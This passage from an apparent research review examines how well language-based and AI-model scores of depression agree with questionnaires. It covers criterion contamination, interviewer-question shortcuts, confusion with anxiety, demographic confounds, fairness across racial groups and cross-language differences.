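Before treatment, the language score ranks the three patients in the same order as the PHQ-9 and correlates with it at more than 0.99. All three then improve, but their language scores hardly change. Pooling the six visits would still give a correlation of 0.78, because Fay is always worse off than Hal on both measures.

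The correlation of −0.31 comes from 751 therapy sessions with 94 clients. Faust and colleagues pooled the sessions without separating each client's usual level from changes around it, so the correlation doesn't show whether a client's language became more positive in the weeks when that client felt better. The correlation was much the same (−0.32) among clients with five or fewer sessions, which suggests that a few long-term clients didn't produce it.

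Faust and colleagues also compared sentiment with the questionnaire's progress alerts, which warn therapists that a client may be deteriorating or about to drop out. Average sentiment differed between the alert categories, but the categories accounted for only about 5% of the variation in sentiment. The alerts depend partly on how distressed a client is, not only on whether the client is improving or deteriorating.

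Burkhardt's therapy messages provide evidence of change at the group level. Among 6,760 clients, those who recovered came to use a more positive tone, less "I" and more "we" than those who did not. Sadness words became less common in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Burkhardt also built a list of words for rewarding activity, such as "accomplish" and "enjoy". As a share of clients' words, these rose by 0.039 percentage points a week in the group that improved and 0.006 in the group that didn't.

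The rise in the improving group is about half a percentage point over 12 weeks. Clients wrote an average of 770 words a week, and at that length the counting error for this list is about 0.7 percentage points. The trend is therefore clear across thousands of clients but would be nearly invisible in one client's week-to-week results.

Tieleman and colleagues report the strongest agreement so far between a questionnaire and ordinary conversation. They work for and hold equity in the company behind Ash, an AI chatbot for mental health. They fine-tuned a language model to estimate users' PHQ-9 totals from their first week of conversations with Ash. In 422 users held out of training, the estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.67 and had an AUC of 0.88. The average error was 4.0 points, whereas guessing the average total for everyone would probably have given an error of about 5.

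The correlation may be high partly because people often describe their mood and sleep to a mental health chatbot unprompted, and those are also questionnaire items. The model's estimates clustered too closely around the middle of the scale. It placed only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms and only 40% of the severely depressed users in the correct severity band.

Each user had filled in the PHQ-9 only once, before the first conversation, so the study could not test whether the estimates track change. Tracking change would probably be difficult, given the size of the errors. If the errors in two estimates were independent, the average error in the difference between them would be 4.0 × √2, or about 5.6 points, which is more than the 5-point change clinicians usually regard as meaningful. The actual error may be smaller, because a user who describes everything dramatically would get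 too high an estimate both times, and the two errors would partly cancel.

The most direct test of tracking uses synthetic dialogues. In *LONGCOUNSEL-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) had language models play both counsellor and client in 7,749 series of five sessions. Each simulated client had a preset PHQ-8 total for every session, and the sequences of totals came from real people's questionnaires. The researchers then tested five existing methods of estimating depression from transcripts, some in several versions.

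On the main set of dialogues, every method estimated single-session scores more accurately than a constant guess, with average errors of 2.6 to 3.3 points compared with 3.9. No method estimated the change between sessions more accurately than a guess of "no change", which was wrong by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the best method. The methods detected at most 40% of the occasions when a client's score crossed the threshold of 10, in either direction.

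Predicting "no change" is a hard baseline to beat because most changes were small and any noise in an estimate adds to its error. The methods did detect some real change, getting the direction right 64% to 83% of the time when a client's total score changed by 5 points or more. Real clients may be harder to track, since the simulated ones had instructions to show their symptoms through particular cues.

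Including earlier sessions in a method's input made its estimates steadier but less responsive to changes in the client's symptoms. In one method, a language model fills in the questionnaire for the client. When clients improved by about 7 points, the model's estimates fell by an average of 3.4 points when it read only the current session and 1.2 points when it also read the earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has recovered.

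## Transcripts that already contain the answers

Some of the highest agreement between language scores and clinical measures comes from interviews about depression itself. Suppose a clinician asks the man with the sleep trouble whether he has slept badly nearly every night for the past two weeks. He says, "Yes, I wake at four," and she marks the symptom as present. A language model that reads the transcript can then match her rating just by recognising that he said yes.

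Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*: a score and its criterion measure draw on the same information, which inflates the agreement between them. The concern is much older than language models. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, by Tong Li and colleagues, traces it to 1941. For an interview about symptoms, the argument runs as follows:

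1. The interviewer asks about each symptom of depression.
2. The interviewer bases the criterion score on the answers.
3. The model reads the same answers.
4. The model can therefore match the criterion by noticing which questions the person answered with a yes.
5. High agreement therefore shows that the model can copy a rating. It doesn't show that the model would detect depression in a conversation where nobody asked.

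The model might still be able to do that, but this kind of test can't show whether it can. Tong Li's team calls such tests "Mirror" evaluations and treats them as tests of reliability, with the model as a second rater of the same interview. The team's examples include the depression interviews that Kebe and colleagues used.

### Two interviews with the same people

To measure the inflation, Tong Li's team interviewed 110 university students twice in one sitting. The students first filled in the PHQ-9 on a computer. A trainee clinical psychologist then took a life history, asking 31 broad questions about their education, relationships, health and plans, and followed it with a structured interview of ten yes-or-no questions about depression in the past two weeks. Each yes added one point to the structured interview total, which served as the criterion.

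Three language models read each transcript and looked for evidence of each symptom. Their instructions were to answer "no" if they found none. For the comparison with the PHQ-9, the team also gave the models that questionnaire's own items. The correlations were:

| Criterion | Transcript | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview total | Structured interview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
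| Interview total | Life history | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| PHQ-9 | Structured interview | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| PHQ-9 | Life history | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.57 alone doesn't prove contamination. The structured interview covers every symptom, so a model that reads it might learn more about how depressed the student is. If so, its ratings should also agree better with other measures of depression, such as the PHQ-9, which the students filled in themselves and which neither interview affected. When the ratings were compared with PHQ-9 scores, the structured interview's advantage almost disappeared.

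The ratings behave much as a slightly inaccurate copy would. The interview total itself correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.58. If a copy correlates with that total at 0.90 and its errors are random, it should correlate with the PHQ-9 at about

$$0.90 \times 0.58 \approx 0.52$$

GPT-4 Turbo's figure was 0.53.

A model that copies the interview answers also copies their mistakes. If a student is embarrassed and denies feeling hopeless, the interviewer and the model both record a no, and the shared mistake counts as agreement. This may explain how the correlation reached 0.90. The ten interview items had an internal consistency of 0.66. If that were the reliability of the total score, even a perfect independent measure of depression could correlate with it at no more than √0.66, or 0.81. The true limit may be higher, because internal consistency can understate reliability when items cover varied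 symptoms. It is fairer to compare the 0.90 with the agreement between human raters of the structured interview, where the median ICC for single items was 0.93.

The PHQ-9 result has two weaknesses. With 110 people, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.40 to 0.67, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the transcripts. When the team correlated ranks instead of scores, the structured interview still had an advantage of 0.06 to 0.11, though this was far smaller than its advantage on the interview total.

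The students also had few symptoms, averaging fewer than two points out of ten, and none scored above eight. A narrow range usually lowers correlations, so the correlations could be higher in patients. The life history always came first, so the effect of interview type can't be separated from the effect of order. The students had also just rated nine symptoms on a screen, which may have made them readier than usual to mention them.

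The life history also included symptom questions, covering sleep, eating and mental health. To check whether this mattered, the team left out one symptom at a time. The correlation fell by about 0.04 without sleep and hardly changed without appetite. But the team never left out both together, and the answers about past mental health problems stayed in the transcripts. The correlation of 0.57 may therefore be too high for a conversation about something like work or a holiday.

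Even with these questions, the models were poor at identifying particular symptoms from the life histories. GPT-4 Turbo found 40% of the symptoms recorded in the structured interview, and only 37% of the symptoms it marked as present had been recorded there. Some misses were unavoidable. For example, one student described healthy eating in the life history but reported a change in appetite in the structured interview. The models' totals could rank students roughly correctly, but a clinician couldn't rely on the models to identify which symptoms a student had.

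### When the interviewer's questions give the answer away

An interviewer's choice of questions can also reveal the answers, even when the criterion is a separate questionnaire. The best-studied example is DAIC-WOZ, the collection of 189 interviews that Lin's 880 configurations rated. Its animated interviewer, Ellie, has 191 set lines, and the person controlling her chooses which one comes next. If a participant has been diagnosed with depression, Ellie may ask how long ago, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. Participants who have never been diagnosed are less likely to hear those questions, so a model can predict a participant's questionnaire answers from Ellie's side of the conversation.

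Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two types of model on 107 of the interviews. The first, Longformer, is a neural network that takes account of word order, and the second is a graph network that uses only which words occur in which interviews. They trained one version of each on the participants' words and another on Ellie's, then tested them on 35 more interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants.

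The results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really are cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The team calculated F1 separately for depressed and non-depressed participants and averaged the two. The last two columns show the scores converted back into numbers of people.

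| Model | F1, participant's words | F1, Ellie's words | Errors in 35, participant's words | Errors in 35, Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 5 | 4 |
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 |

The graph network's advantage from Ellie's words thus amounts to one person. Still, it is remarkable that the network did as well with her words as with the participants'. She used only 232 different words in the training interviews, while the participants used 5,858, and she said nothing about how she felt.

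Burdisso and colleagues then tested which half of Ellie's lines was more predictive. Longformer scored 0.84 from the second half alone, where she asks about past mental health problems, and 0.60 from the first half alone. In one interview, the graph network used just four of her questions from the second half to reach its classification. It did not use the question about whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression, which was less informative than the follow-up questions, presumably because Ellie also asks it of people who answer no.

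To show how much this shortcut could raise scores, the team combined the two graph networks and flagged only participants both had flagged. This produced an F1 score of 0.90, the highest then reported for this collection from text alone. Several earlier studies had credited their good results to using Ellie's questions as context for the answers, but some of that improvement may have come from the same shortcut.

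The shortcut looks weaker in a later test. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that had not been used for training or choosing settings. Longformer did better with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). The graph network scored 0.59 with the participants' words and 0.62 with Ellie's. That network had scored 0.85 with the participants' words on the 35 interviews, but the team had also used those interviews to choose settings, so the earlier scores were probably too high for both speakers. Ellie's questions still contain information about who is depressed, but they are not reliably better predictors than the participants' answers.

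The most extreme result comes from ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 others. Longformer detected depression with an F1 score of 0.98 using only the interviewers' words, compared with 0.79 using the participants' words. Follow-up questions may not fully explain this result, because the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

Transcription may have contributed. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between a participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and ran speech recognition on them. In a sample transcript from another collection that they processed this way, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably produced from silence. If that happened often, the "interviewer's words" would partly reflect how long participants paused, which may well be a sign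 of depression but isn't part of the interviewer's wording.

Removing the interviewer's lines before scoring is a simple precaution, but it helps only partly because the participant's replies remain. Someone who says "I haven't gone since I was a teenager" still reveals a history of therapy, and they mention it only because Ellie asked.

### The case for asking directly

Asking people about their mental state and scoring what they say is reasonable. Questionnaires also ask directly, and this is not usually considered a flaw. In *Beyond rating scales*, Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023) argue that a person's own description can be a measure in its own right, and that a questionnaire is only another imperfect approximation of the same state.

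Part of their argument is that a fixed set of answers leaves a lot out. They asked 100 people "How are you feeling?" and then gave them a standard list of 20 feelings to rate. Only 13 had used any of the listed words in their own answers. The free answers were 4.8 times as varied as the ratings, by a measure from information theory. The researchers acknowledge that more information doesn't guarantee better measurement, since much of it may be unrelated to mental health.

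This approach has produced strong results. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), Kjell, Sikström and colleagues asked 608 Americans, "Overall in your life, are you in harmony or not?", and a similar question about satisfaction. Before seeing any questionnaire, people answered each question both with ten descriptive words and with a short text. The researchers then used embeddings of the answers to train a supervised model. In people whose data had not been used to fit the model, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with scores on a harmony questionnaire and at 0.80 with scores on a satisfaction questionnaire.

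The team compares these figures with the questionnaires' reliability, which it puts at 0.71 to 0.84 and describes as a theoretical upper limit. The formula for observed correlations gives a higher limit because it takes the square root of the reliability. The harmony questionnaire has five items with an average correlation of 0.76, which gives an alpha of 0.94 and a limit of 0.97. Retest reliability gives a lower limit (0.88 for a reliability of 0.77), but it counts real changes over weeks as error, and these people completed everything in one session. There was probably more room for improvement than the comparison suggests, although 0.85 is very high for two such different ways of answering.

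Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, applied the method to mental health problems. They asked 963 people, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?", and a similar question about worry. Participants answered each question four times, first by writing single words, phrases and at least a paragraph, in random order, and then by choosing words from a list. The paragraph about depression correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.69. All eight answers together reached 0.78, about the same as the team's estimate of the questionnaire's reliability (0.79). About half the people recruited had reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, which widens the range of scores and tends to raise correlations.

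The team then finalized the models, registered them publicly and tested them on 145 new people more than three years after collecting the original data. Correlations with the depression and anxiety questionnaires ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Scores from the written paragraphs also matched or beat the questionnaires in 9 of 12 comparisons with sick leave and healthcare visits. This is better evidence that the language scores are a separate measure than their agreement with the PHQ-9, because a score that only reproduced a questionnaire would have no obvious reason to outperform it. But the questionnaires were weak comparators, since the PHQ-9's correlations with sick leave and visits in the new sample were only 0.22 to 0.35.

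Tong Li's team classifies as "Mirror" a study in which people wrote about their depression, because the writing task covered the same symptoms and the same two weeks as the PHQ-9. This overlap does not seem to be criterion contamination, since nobody calculates the PHQ-9 total from the written answer. Respondents describe the same period once in words and again by ticking boxes, much as they would with two questionnaires. Agreement between the two is evidence that the written answer can substitute for the questionnaire, although response habits that affect both may explain part of it.

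A more recent study from the same research group does have a contaminated criterion. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a model on people's answers about their mental health, suicidal thoughts, medical history and depression. In 212 new people, the model's scores correlated at 0.82 with the average judgement of two or three psychotherapists about how much support each person needed. But the therapists had read the same answers, along with questionnaire results and other records, so the results are not fully independent, as the researchers acknowledge.

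They also point out that 0.82 is higher than the correlation between two individual therapists, 0.78. But 0.82 is the model's correlation with the therapists' average rating, which is easier to match than one person's. The model correlated 0.77 and 0.73 with the two therapists separately, so it agreed with each of them slightly less than they agreed with each other. Its correlation was 0.77 with the PHQ-9, 0.16 with healthcare visits and 0.09 with sick days.

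### When nobody asks

Good results on answers to direct questions are weak evidence of how well a model will work on other kinds of text. Plank and colleagues trained models on each of three collections of text and tested each model on all three. The first collection contained 500 people's answers to a direct question about their depression. The second contained posts by 80 Reddit users. The third contained texts by 601 outpatients at a German clinic about how their problems developed and what they wanted treatment for. The table gives correlations with a depression questionnaire for one type of model. When a model was tested on the same collection it was trained on, the test used people left out of the training.

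| Trained on | Tested on direct answers | Tested on Reddit posts | Tested on clinic intake texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Reddit posts | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Clinic intake texts | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Every model did best on the direct answers, whatever texts it was trained on. Even the model trained on intake texts did better on the direct answers than on other intake texts. So a high correlation partly reflects how much people were prompted to say about depression, and partly how good the model is. The collections also differ in language, questionnaire and type of participant, and the Reddit sample is small, so the question people were asked can't account for all of the variation. But the drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.19 is large, equivalent to a fall in shared variance from 48% to 4%.

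On the other two collections, the model trained on direct answers did about as well as Contextualized Construct Representation, the method that compares a text with questionnaire items. Plank and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something about depression itself and not just the habits of one group of writers. That may be true, but a clinic with intake texts like those in the two collections would still get a score that correlates with depression at about 0.2.

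Whether a direct question is appropriate therefore depends on how the score will be used. If a clinic wants to replace the PHQ-9 with a written question, the results from Gu and colleagues are relevant because its patients would do the same task. The main open question is whether a few minutes of writing gives the clinic any information that the nine PHQ-9 items don't. *Beyond rating scales* calls for validating each model separately in the population and setting where people will use it.

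It would be misleading to cite the same results in support of a product that scores phone calls or ordinary therapy sessions. A fair test of such a product needs conversations that would have taken place anyway and a criterion not derived from them. Researchers should also report how well the other speaker's words alone predict the criterion, as Chen and colleagues did for doctors and staff.

Many real consultations fall between these two situations, because doctors often ask about sleep and mood. Software that turns the patient's replies into a symptom rating could save time on paperwork and provide a check on the scoring. But its accuracy would depend on the doctor's questions. If doctors asked fewer of them because they trusted the software to detect depression, it would lose much of the information that made it accurate.

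## What else the scores measure, and for whom they hold

Suppose a woman has severe anxiety but no depression. She enjoys her weekends, eats well and doesn't feel hopeless. She tells an interviewer, "I worry about everything. I lie there thinking I'll lose my job, and I hate that I can't stop." Six of her 19 words are first-person singular pronouns, and three are negative ("worry", "lose" and "hate"). She should score high on general distress and low on depression. But many depression scores would probably be high too, because they rely on these kinds of words.

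A score has *discriminant validity* if it relates more weakly to conditions and traits it is not meant to measure than to its target. It *transfers* if it still works for new groups of people or in new settings. A score can have either property without the other. A score of general distress might work equally well in Texas and Turin but fail to distinguish anxiety from depression in either place. Another score might separate anxiety from depression among American students but be useless for Italian pensioners.

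Depression and anxiety often occur together, so even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with anxiety. A depression score lacks discriminant validity only if it correlates with anxiety more strongly than that overlap would explain.

### Depression, anxiety or general distress

Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, interviewed 486 people in Philadelphia. Of these, 61 were in an episode of major depression, 106 had generalised anxiety disorder, 167 had both and 152 had neither. The interviewers began with open questions about recent problems and areas of life such as family, work and money. Assistants who did not know the diagnoses transcribed the answers, which averaged 897 words. The interviewers then asked about symptoms and rated the severity of each condition from 0 to 8. The two ratings correlated at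 0.55.

The table shows how strongly some of the features were related to each rating, after adjusting for age and sex. The values are on the same scale as a correlation, and a dash means the relation was not statistically significant.

| Feature | Depression | Depression, with anxiety held constant | Anxiety | Anxiety, with depression held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" words | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | – |
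| Sadness words | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.18 | – |
| Negative emotion words | 0.13 | – | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Anxiety words | – | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Negations | – | – | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Total words | 0.18 | – | 0.14 | – |
| Existing depression score | 0.12 | – | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The overlap between the conditions explains much of this pattern. If "I" words were related only to depression, they would still correlate with anxiety at about 0.24 × 0.55, or 0.13, close to the observed 0.15. If negative emotion words were related only to anxiety, they would still correlate with depression at 0.23 × 0.55, or 0.13, which matches the observed figure. Depressed people in these interviews may therefore have used more negative emotion words only because many of them were also anxious.

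The last row of the table shows that a ready-made score may not measure what it was built to measure. Earlier researchers had trained the model behind that row to detect depression, but its scores were more strongly related to anxiety than to depression, and their link with depression disappeared once anxiety was held constant.

The anxious woman's negative words therefore fit her condition. Her frequent use of "I" is less typical of anxiety, but a relation of 0.17 is much too weak to suggest depression in one person, and she may simply talk that way.

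Stade and colleagues also combined all the features in supervised models. Language explained 14% of the variation shared by the depression and anxiety ratings (a correlation of 0.37). After the team removed the variation in depression that age, sex and anxiety could predict, language explained 5% of what was left (0.22). The equivalent figure for anxiety was 8% (0.28). The models were therefore better at detecting distress than at identifying its kind.

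The interviewers had heard the opening answers before they rated anyone, so some of this agreement may be due to criterion contamination. But about 240 of the participants also filled in a questionnaire roughly three weeks later, and "I" words were again related to depression and not to anxiety.

In the pooled study *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, Tackman and colleagues found that holding negative emotionality (a general tendency to feel bad) constant greatly weakened the link between depression and "I" words. Holding depression constant did not greatly weaken the link between negative emotionality and "I" words. These findings are compatible with the earlier result on anxiety, because generalised anxiety is only one form of negative emotionality, and much general distress remains after researchers account for it. Frequent use of "I" is better evidence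 of depression than of anxiety, but it may mostly reflect a tendency to feel bad.

A depression score can also mistakenly pick up conditions other than anxiety. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) trained a depression model on the tweets of 1,006 people who had also answered questionnaires about eight other aspects of mental health. The model's predictions were weak and not specific to depression. In *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, 27 of the 31 LIWC categories related to loneliness were also related to depression.

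*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) criticises studies that label people as depressed because they belong to a depression forum or say online that they have depression. Anxious and lonely people join such forums too, so a model trained on these labels may learn the language of people who seek support online.

### Predicting depression through something else

A supervised model can also score well by detecting who someone is. Suppose a model has learned nothing about depression and only picks up a mixture of age, gender, income and education. Say this mixture correlates at 0.40 with the PHQ-9, and the model's score correlates at 0.75 with the mixture (both figures are invented). The score will then correlate with the PHQ-9 at

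$$0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$$

which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that is reasonable for a genuine language score.

This model could pass most of the usual checks. It would work on people held out of training, because they come from the same population. Its scores would be higher on average for people with a diagnosis. If poorer people in the sample took more sick leave, the scores would also correlate with sick leave. They could even correlate more with depression than with anxiety, if the mixture did. Looking at the most influential words might not expose the problem either, because, as Plank and colleagues point out, grammatical errors can reveal a person's education without showing up in any single word.

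A better check is to compare people who are alike in age, gender, income and education. The partial correlation does this statistically. With *s* for the score, *d* for depression and *z* for the mixture, it is

$$r_{sd \cdot z} = \frac{r_{sd} - r_{sz}\,r_{dz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sz}^2)(1-r_{dz}^2)}}$$

For the imaginary model, the numerator is 0.30 − (0.75 × 0.40) = 0. Stade and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for age and sex in their main analyses, but not for income or education.

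Adjustment can also remove too much. The more distressed people in Philadelphia talked less about work, which the team thinks may partly reflect unemployment. If some of them lost their jobs because they were depressed, adjusting for employment would remove part of the effect of their depression. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the adjustment, and explain which of the traits depression could have changed.

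Talkativeness is particularly hard to adjust for because its relation to depression depends on the task. In the Philadelphia study, people with more severe depression said more, probably because they had more problems to report. But when Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025) asked people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia to talk about their past week, the depressed speakers averaged 120 words and the others 135 (*Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*). A model trained on the first study to treat long answers as a sign of depression would be wrong in the second.

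Using percentages instead of raw counts does not solve this. If someone answers "No" to seven questions and says 200 words in total, those seven words give a negation rate of 3.5%. In a 900-word interview, the same seven words would give 0.8%, so the rate partly measures how briefly the person answered the other questions.

### From one kind of text to another

In an unfinished draft, Plank and colleagues argue that models should have to pass a transfer test like theirs on direct answers, Reddit posts and clinic intake texts. If depression affects how people express themselves, its effects should appear in every kind of text, whereas an accidental clue such as a forum's slang will usually appear in only one.

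They regard this test as necessary but not sufficient. Income can affect the wording of both emails and therapy sessions, so a model that detected only income could pass. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on accidental clues, or people may express depression differently in different kinds of text.

There is good evidence that the link between language and depression depends on the task. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* gave adults with symptoms eight language tasks. Five features were related to depression, but only in three of the tasks, and the features differed between those tasks. No feature was related to depression or anxiety across all eight. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that depressive symptoms were related to the language people used in negative personal stories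 but not in positive ones.

The link between negation and symptoms can change direction from one setting to another, so a model can't assign words like "not" a fixed clinical meaning. In Philadelphia, anxious people used fewer negations, and depression had no clear relation to them. When the interviewer asks whether there have been any difficulties with family, "no" means that things are fine, so people with few problems say it often. When Amorese and colleagues let people talk freely about their week, negations made up 2.6% of depressed speakers' words and 1.9% of other speakers'.

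Contextualized Construct Representation, which compares a text with questionnaire items, can't pick up one sample's accidental clues, but it may favour text that merely sounds like a questionnaire. Plank and colleagues describe a correction for this called *anchoring*, which uses items that describe the absence of a symptom as well as items that describe its presence. The score for a text with embedding *t* becomes

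$$\cos(t,\ \mu_{present} - \mu_{absent})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average embedding of one set of items. Both sets have the same formal style, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the style and leave the difference in meaning.

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) tested a similar method for depression, anxiety and worry. Scores agreed well with clinical measures when people described themselves in single words or short phrases, or chose words from a list. When people wrote ordinary text, scores agreed less well with the clinical measures and between two halves of the same response. This seriously limits the method's use on transcripts, which consist of ordinary talk.

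*COMPASS 2.0* (2026) identifies a different problem. Questionnaire items about the same condition are worded similarly, so their embeddings lie close together. For 86% of the items in the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, the closest item from outside the questionnaire came from another anxiety questionnaire. This grouping carries over to the scores that people's language receives on each item.

As a result, a text that is close to an item about low mood will usually also be close to one about hopelessness, even if the speaker has only one of the two symptoms. The wording of the questionnaires could make scores on the depression items rise and fall together across patients, and separately from scores on the anxiety items, which would look like discriminant validity. A convincing test needs separate ratings of both conditions for each patient, as in the Philadelphia study.

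### Differences between Black and white Americans

A score can be unfair to a group in two ways, which a simple equation separates. For a person in group *g*,

$$\text{score} = a_g + b_g \times \text{severity} + \text{error}$$

If $a_g$ differs between groups, equally depressed people get different scores, and a single threshold will flag too many people in one group or too few in another. Separate thresholds could fix that. If $b_g$ is close to zero in one group, the score contains almost no information about depression in that group, and no threshold will help.

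Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white, matched for age and gender. White users with higher PHQ-9 depression scores used "I" more often. Black users used "I" more than white users overall, but their use of it was unrelated to their depression scores. A single threshold for "I" would therefore flag more Black users without helping to identify which of them were depressed.

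The team also trained models on each group's posts and tested them on people from both groups who had been left out of the training. The table gives the correlations with PHQ-9 scores for models based on words, phrases, LIWC categories and topics.

| Trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The gap between the correlations of 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to put down to chance. With 434 people in each group, the 95% intervals are about 0.31 to 0.47 and 0.04 to 0.22. The correlations correspond to 15% and less than 2% of shared variance. Models built on BERT embeddings had the same problem.

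A shortage of Black people in the training data, the usual explanation for results like these, can't be the whole explanation here, because the model trained only on Black users' posts did no better on other Black users. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not affect Black people's language in the same way, or may affect things they did not measure, such as tone of voice. The two groups may also differ in what they are willing to post on Facebook or in how they answer the PHQ-9. Race clearly changed the link with depression for only 5 of 23 topics about negative emotion.

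*Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* also found that race changed how a combined speech and language score related to positive symptoms (such as hallucinations and delusions) and negative symptoms (such as lack of motivation). White participants had a very different pattern from all other groups. Gender affected the average level of some features but not their relation to symptoms, so it changed $a_g$ in the equation but not $b_g$.

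Several speech measures also varied with race, income and education among the people with schizophrenia who told their life stories twice, months apart. A difference in averages is weaker evidence of unfairness because the groups' symptoms might really differ. Transcription errors, which are more common for some groups, can also shift the averages.

### Fairness tests on clinical interviews

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested two models on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. One of them, a fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, detected 71% of depressed white participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants.

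However, only three of the 28 Hispanic participants had depression. The model missed all three, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0% to about 71%. This result justifies collecting more data, but it can't be used to estimate how well the model would detect depression in Hispanic patients.

The other model, GPT-4o-mini, read one or more example interviews before classifying each new one. With one example, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for white participants, so it performed best on a different group than the first model did. This ranking is also uncertain because only nine African American participants were depressed.

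A study by Junias and colleagues shows that a single measure of fairness can be misleading. They calculated fairness as 1 minus the gap between two groups in the share of depressed people detected, so a perfect score is 1. When they retrained Mental-RoBERTa with a penalty for treating groups differently, its fairness rose to 0.98 or higher because the model flagged nearly everyone as depressed. Its sensitivity and balanced accuracy imply that it flagged about 84% of the people without depression in every group. A second method, which concentrated on whichever group the model handled worst, raised fairness less but kept the model more accurate.

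GPT-4o-mini's results differed between men and women in a way the fairness measure does not capture. With one example, the model detected 74% of depressed men and 81% of depressed women, for a fairness of 0.93. But only 38% of the men it flagged were depressed, compared with 67% of the women. A clinic that followed up every flag would call in about five men without depression for every three with it, compared with one woman for every two. This gap arises partly because depression was less common among the men, but they would still be called in unnecessarily.

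### "I" and "we" in other languages

Languages differ in how often speakers need pronouns. Italian and Romanian speakers can usually leave out "I" because the verb ending shows who is speaking. In the recordings that Amorese and colleagues analysed, "I" words made up 7.5% of English speakers' words, 3.8% of Italian speakers' and 3.5% of Russian speakers'. The gap between depressed speakers (5.6%) and others (4.3%) was much smaller. Healthy English speakers therefore probably used "I" words more often than depressed Italian speakers, and a threshold set for English speakers would not work for Italian speakers.

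Other figures from this study suggest that word lists in different languages don't measure the same thing. The Italian speakers' average for "they" was exactly zero. Positive emotion words made up 4.8% of the Russian speakers' words and 1.2% of the words in each of the other languages, a fourfold difference that is unlikely to reflect an equally large difference in mood. The Russian speakers were students with an average age of about 17, sorted by a questionnaire, while the depressed speakers in the other two countries were adults with a diagnosis. Age and type of sample could explain some of the differences between languages.

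In a Romanian study, 62 patients with depression and 43 healthy people talked for about five minutes about something they enjoyed, and the Romanian version of LIWC counted their words. Surprisingly, the patients did not use "I" significantly more than the healthy people, and they seemed to favour "we". The researchers suggest grammar and culture as explanations. Medication or chance could also explain the result, since all the patients took medication and the sample was small.

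Grammar is a good explanation for the missing "I" effect. In an earlier comparison of LIWC in several languages, "I" made up 1.17% of words in Romanian and 2.78% in English. If depression raised the Romanian rate by 30%, roughly the increase in Amorese and colleagues' recordings, the difference would be about 0.35 percentage points. The standard deviation between texts in the language comparison was 1.12 points. With that much variation, a study of 62 patients and 43 controls would miss a difference that small about two times in three. The topic may also have weakened the effect, since depressive symptoms were unrelated to language in people's positive stories.

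Grammar is a much weaker explanation for the more frequent "we", because Romanian speakers can drop that pronoun too. The healthy speakers came from the same culture, so culture could explain the difference only if depression itself takes a different form in Romania, perhaps with more talk of family. Medication is hard to rule out because the researchers did not record which drugs people took, but there is no obvious reason why an antidepressant would make someone say "we" more often.

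Chance is a more plausible explanation for the Romanian patients' greater use of "we". The researchers compared the groups on more than 50 word categories, and at the usual 5% level, two or three would be expected to differ significantly even if depression had no effect on language. Amorese and colleagues found no significant difference in "we" between depressed and other speakers in the three languages they studied. The Romanian patients also used fewer words about belonging to a group, which fits poorly with a real increase in "we".

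The interviewers' questions may also have contributed to the result. They asked some patients to describe something they had enjoyed before becoming ill. That wording probably explains much of the patients' heavier use of the past tense (10.8% of words, compared with 6.5%), and memories of happier times may involve other people more. To find out, researchers would need to ask patients and healthy people the same question and count verb endings as well as pronouns.

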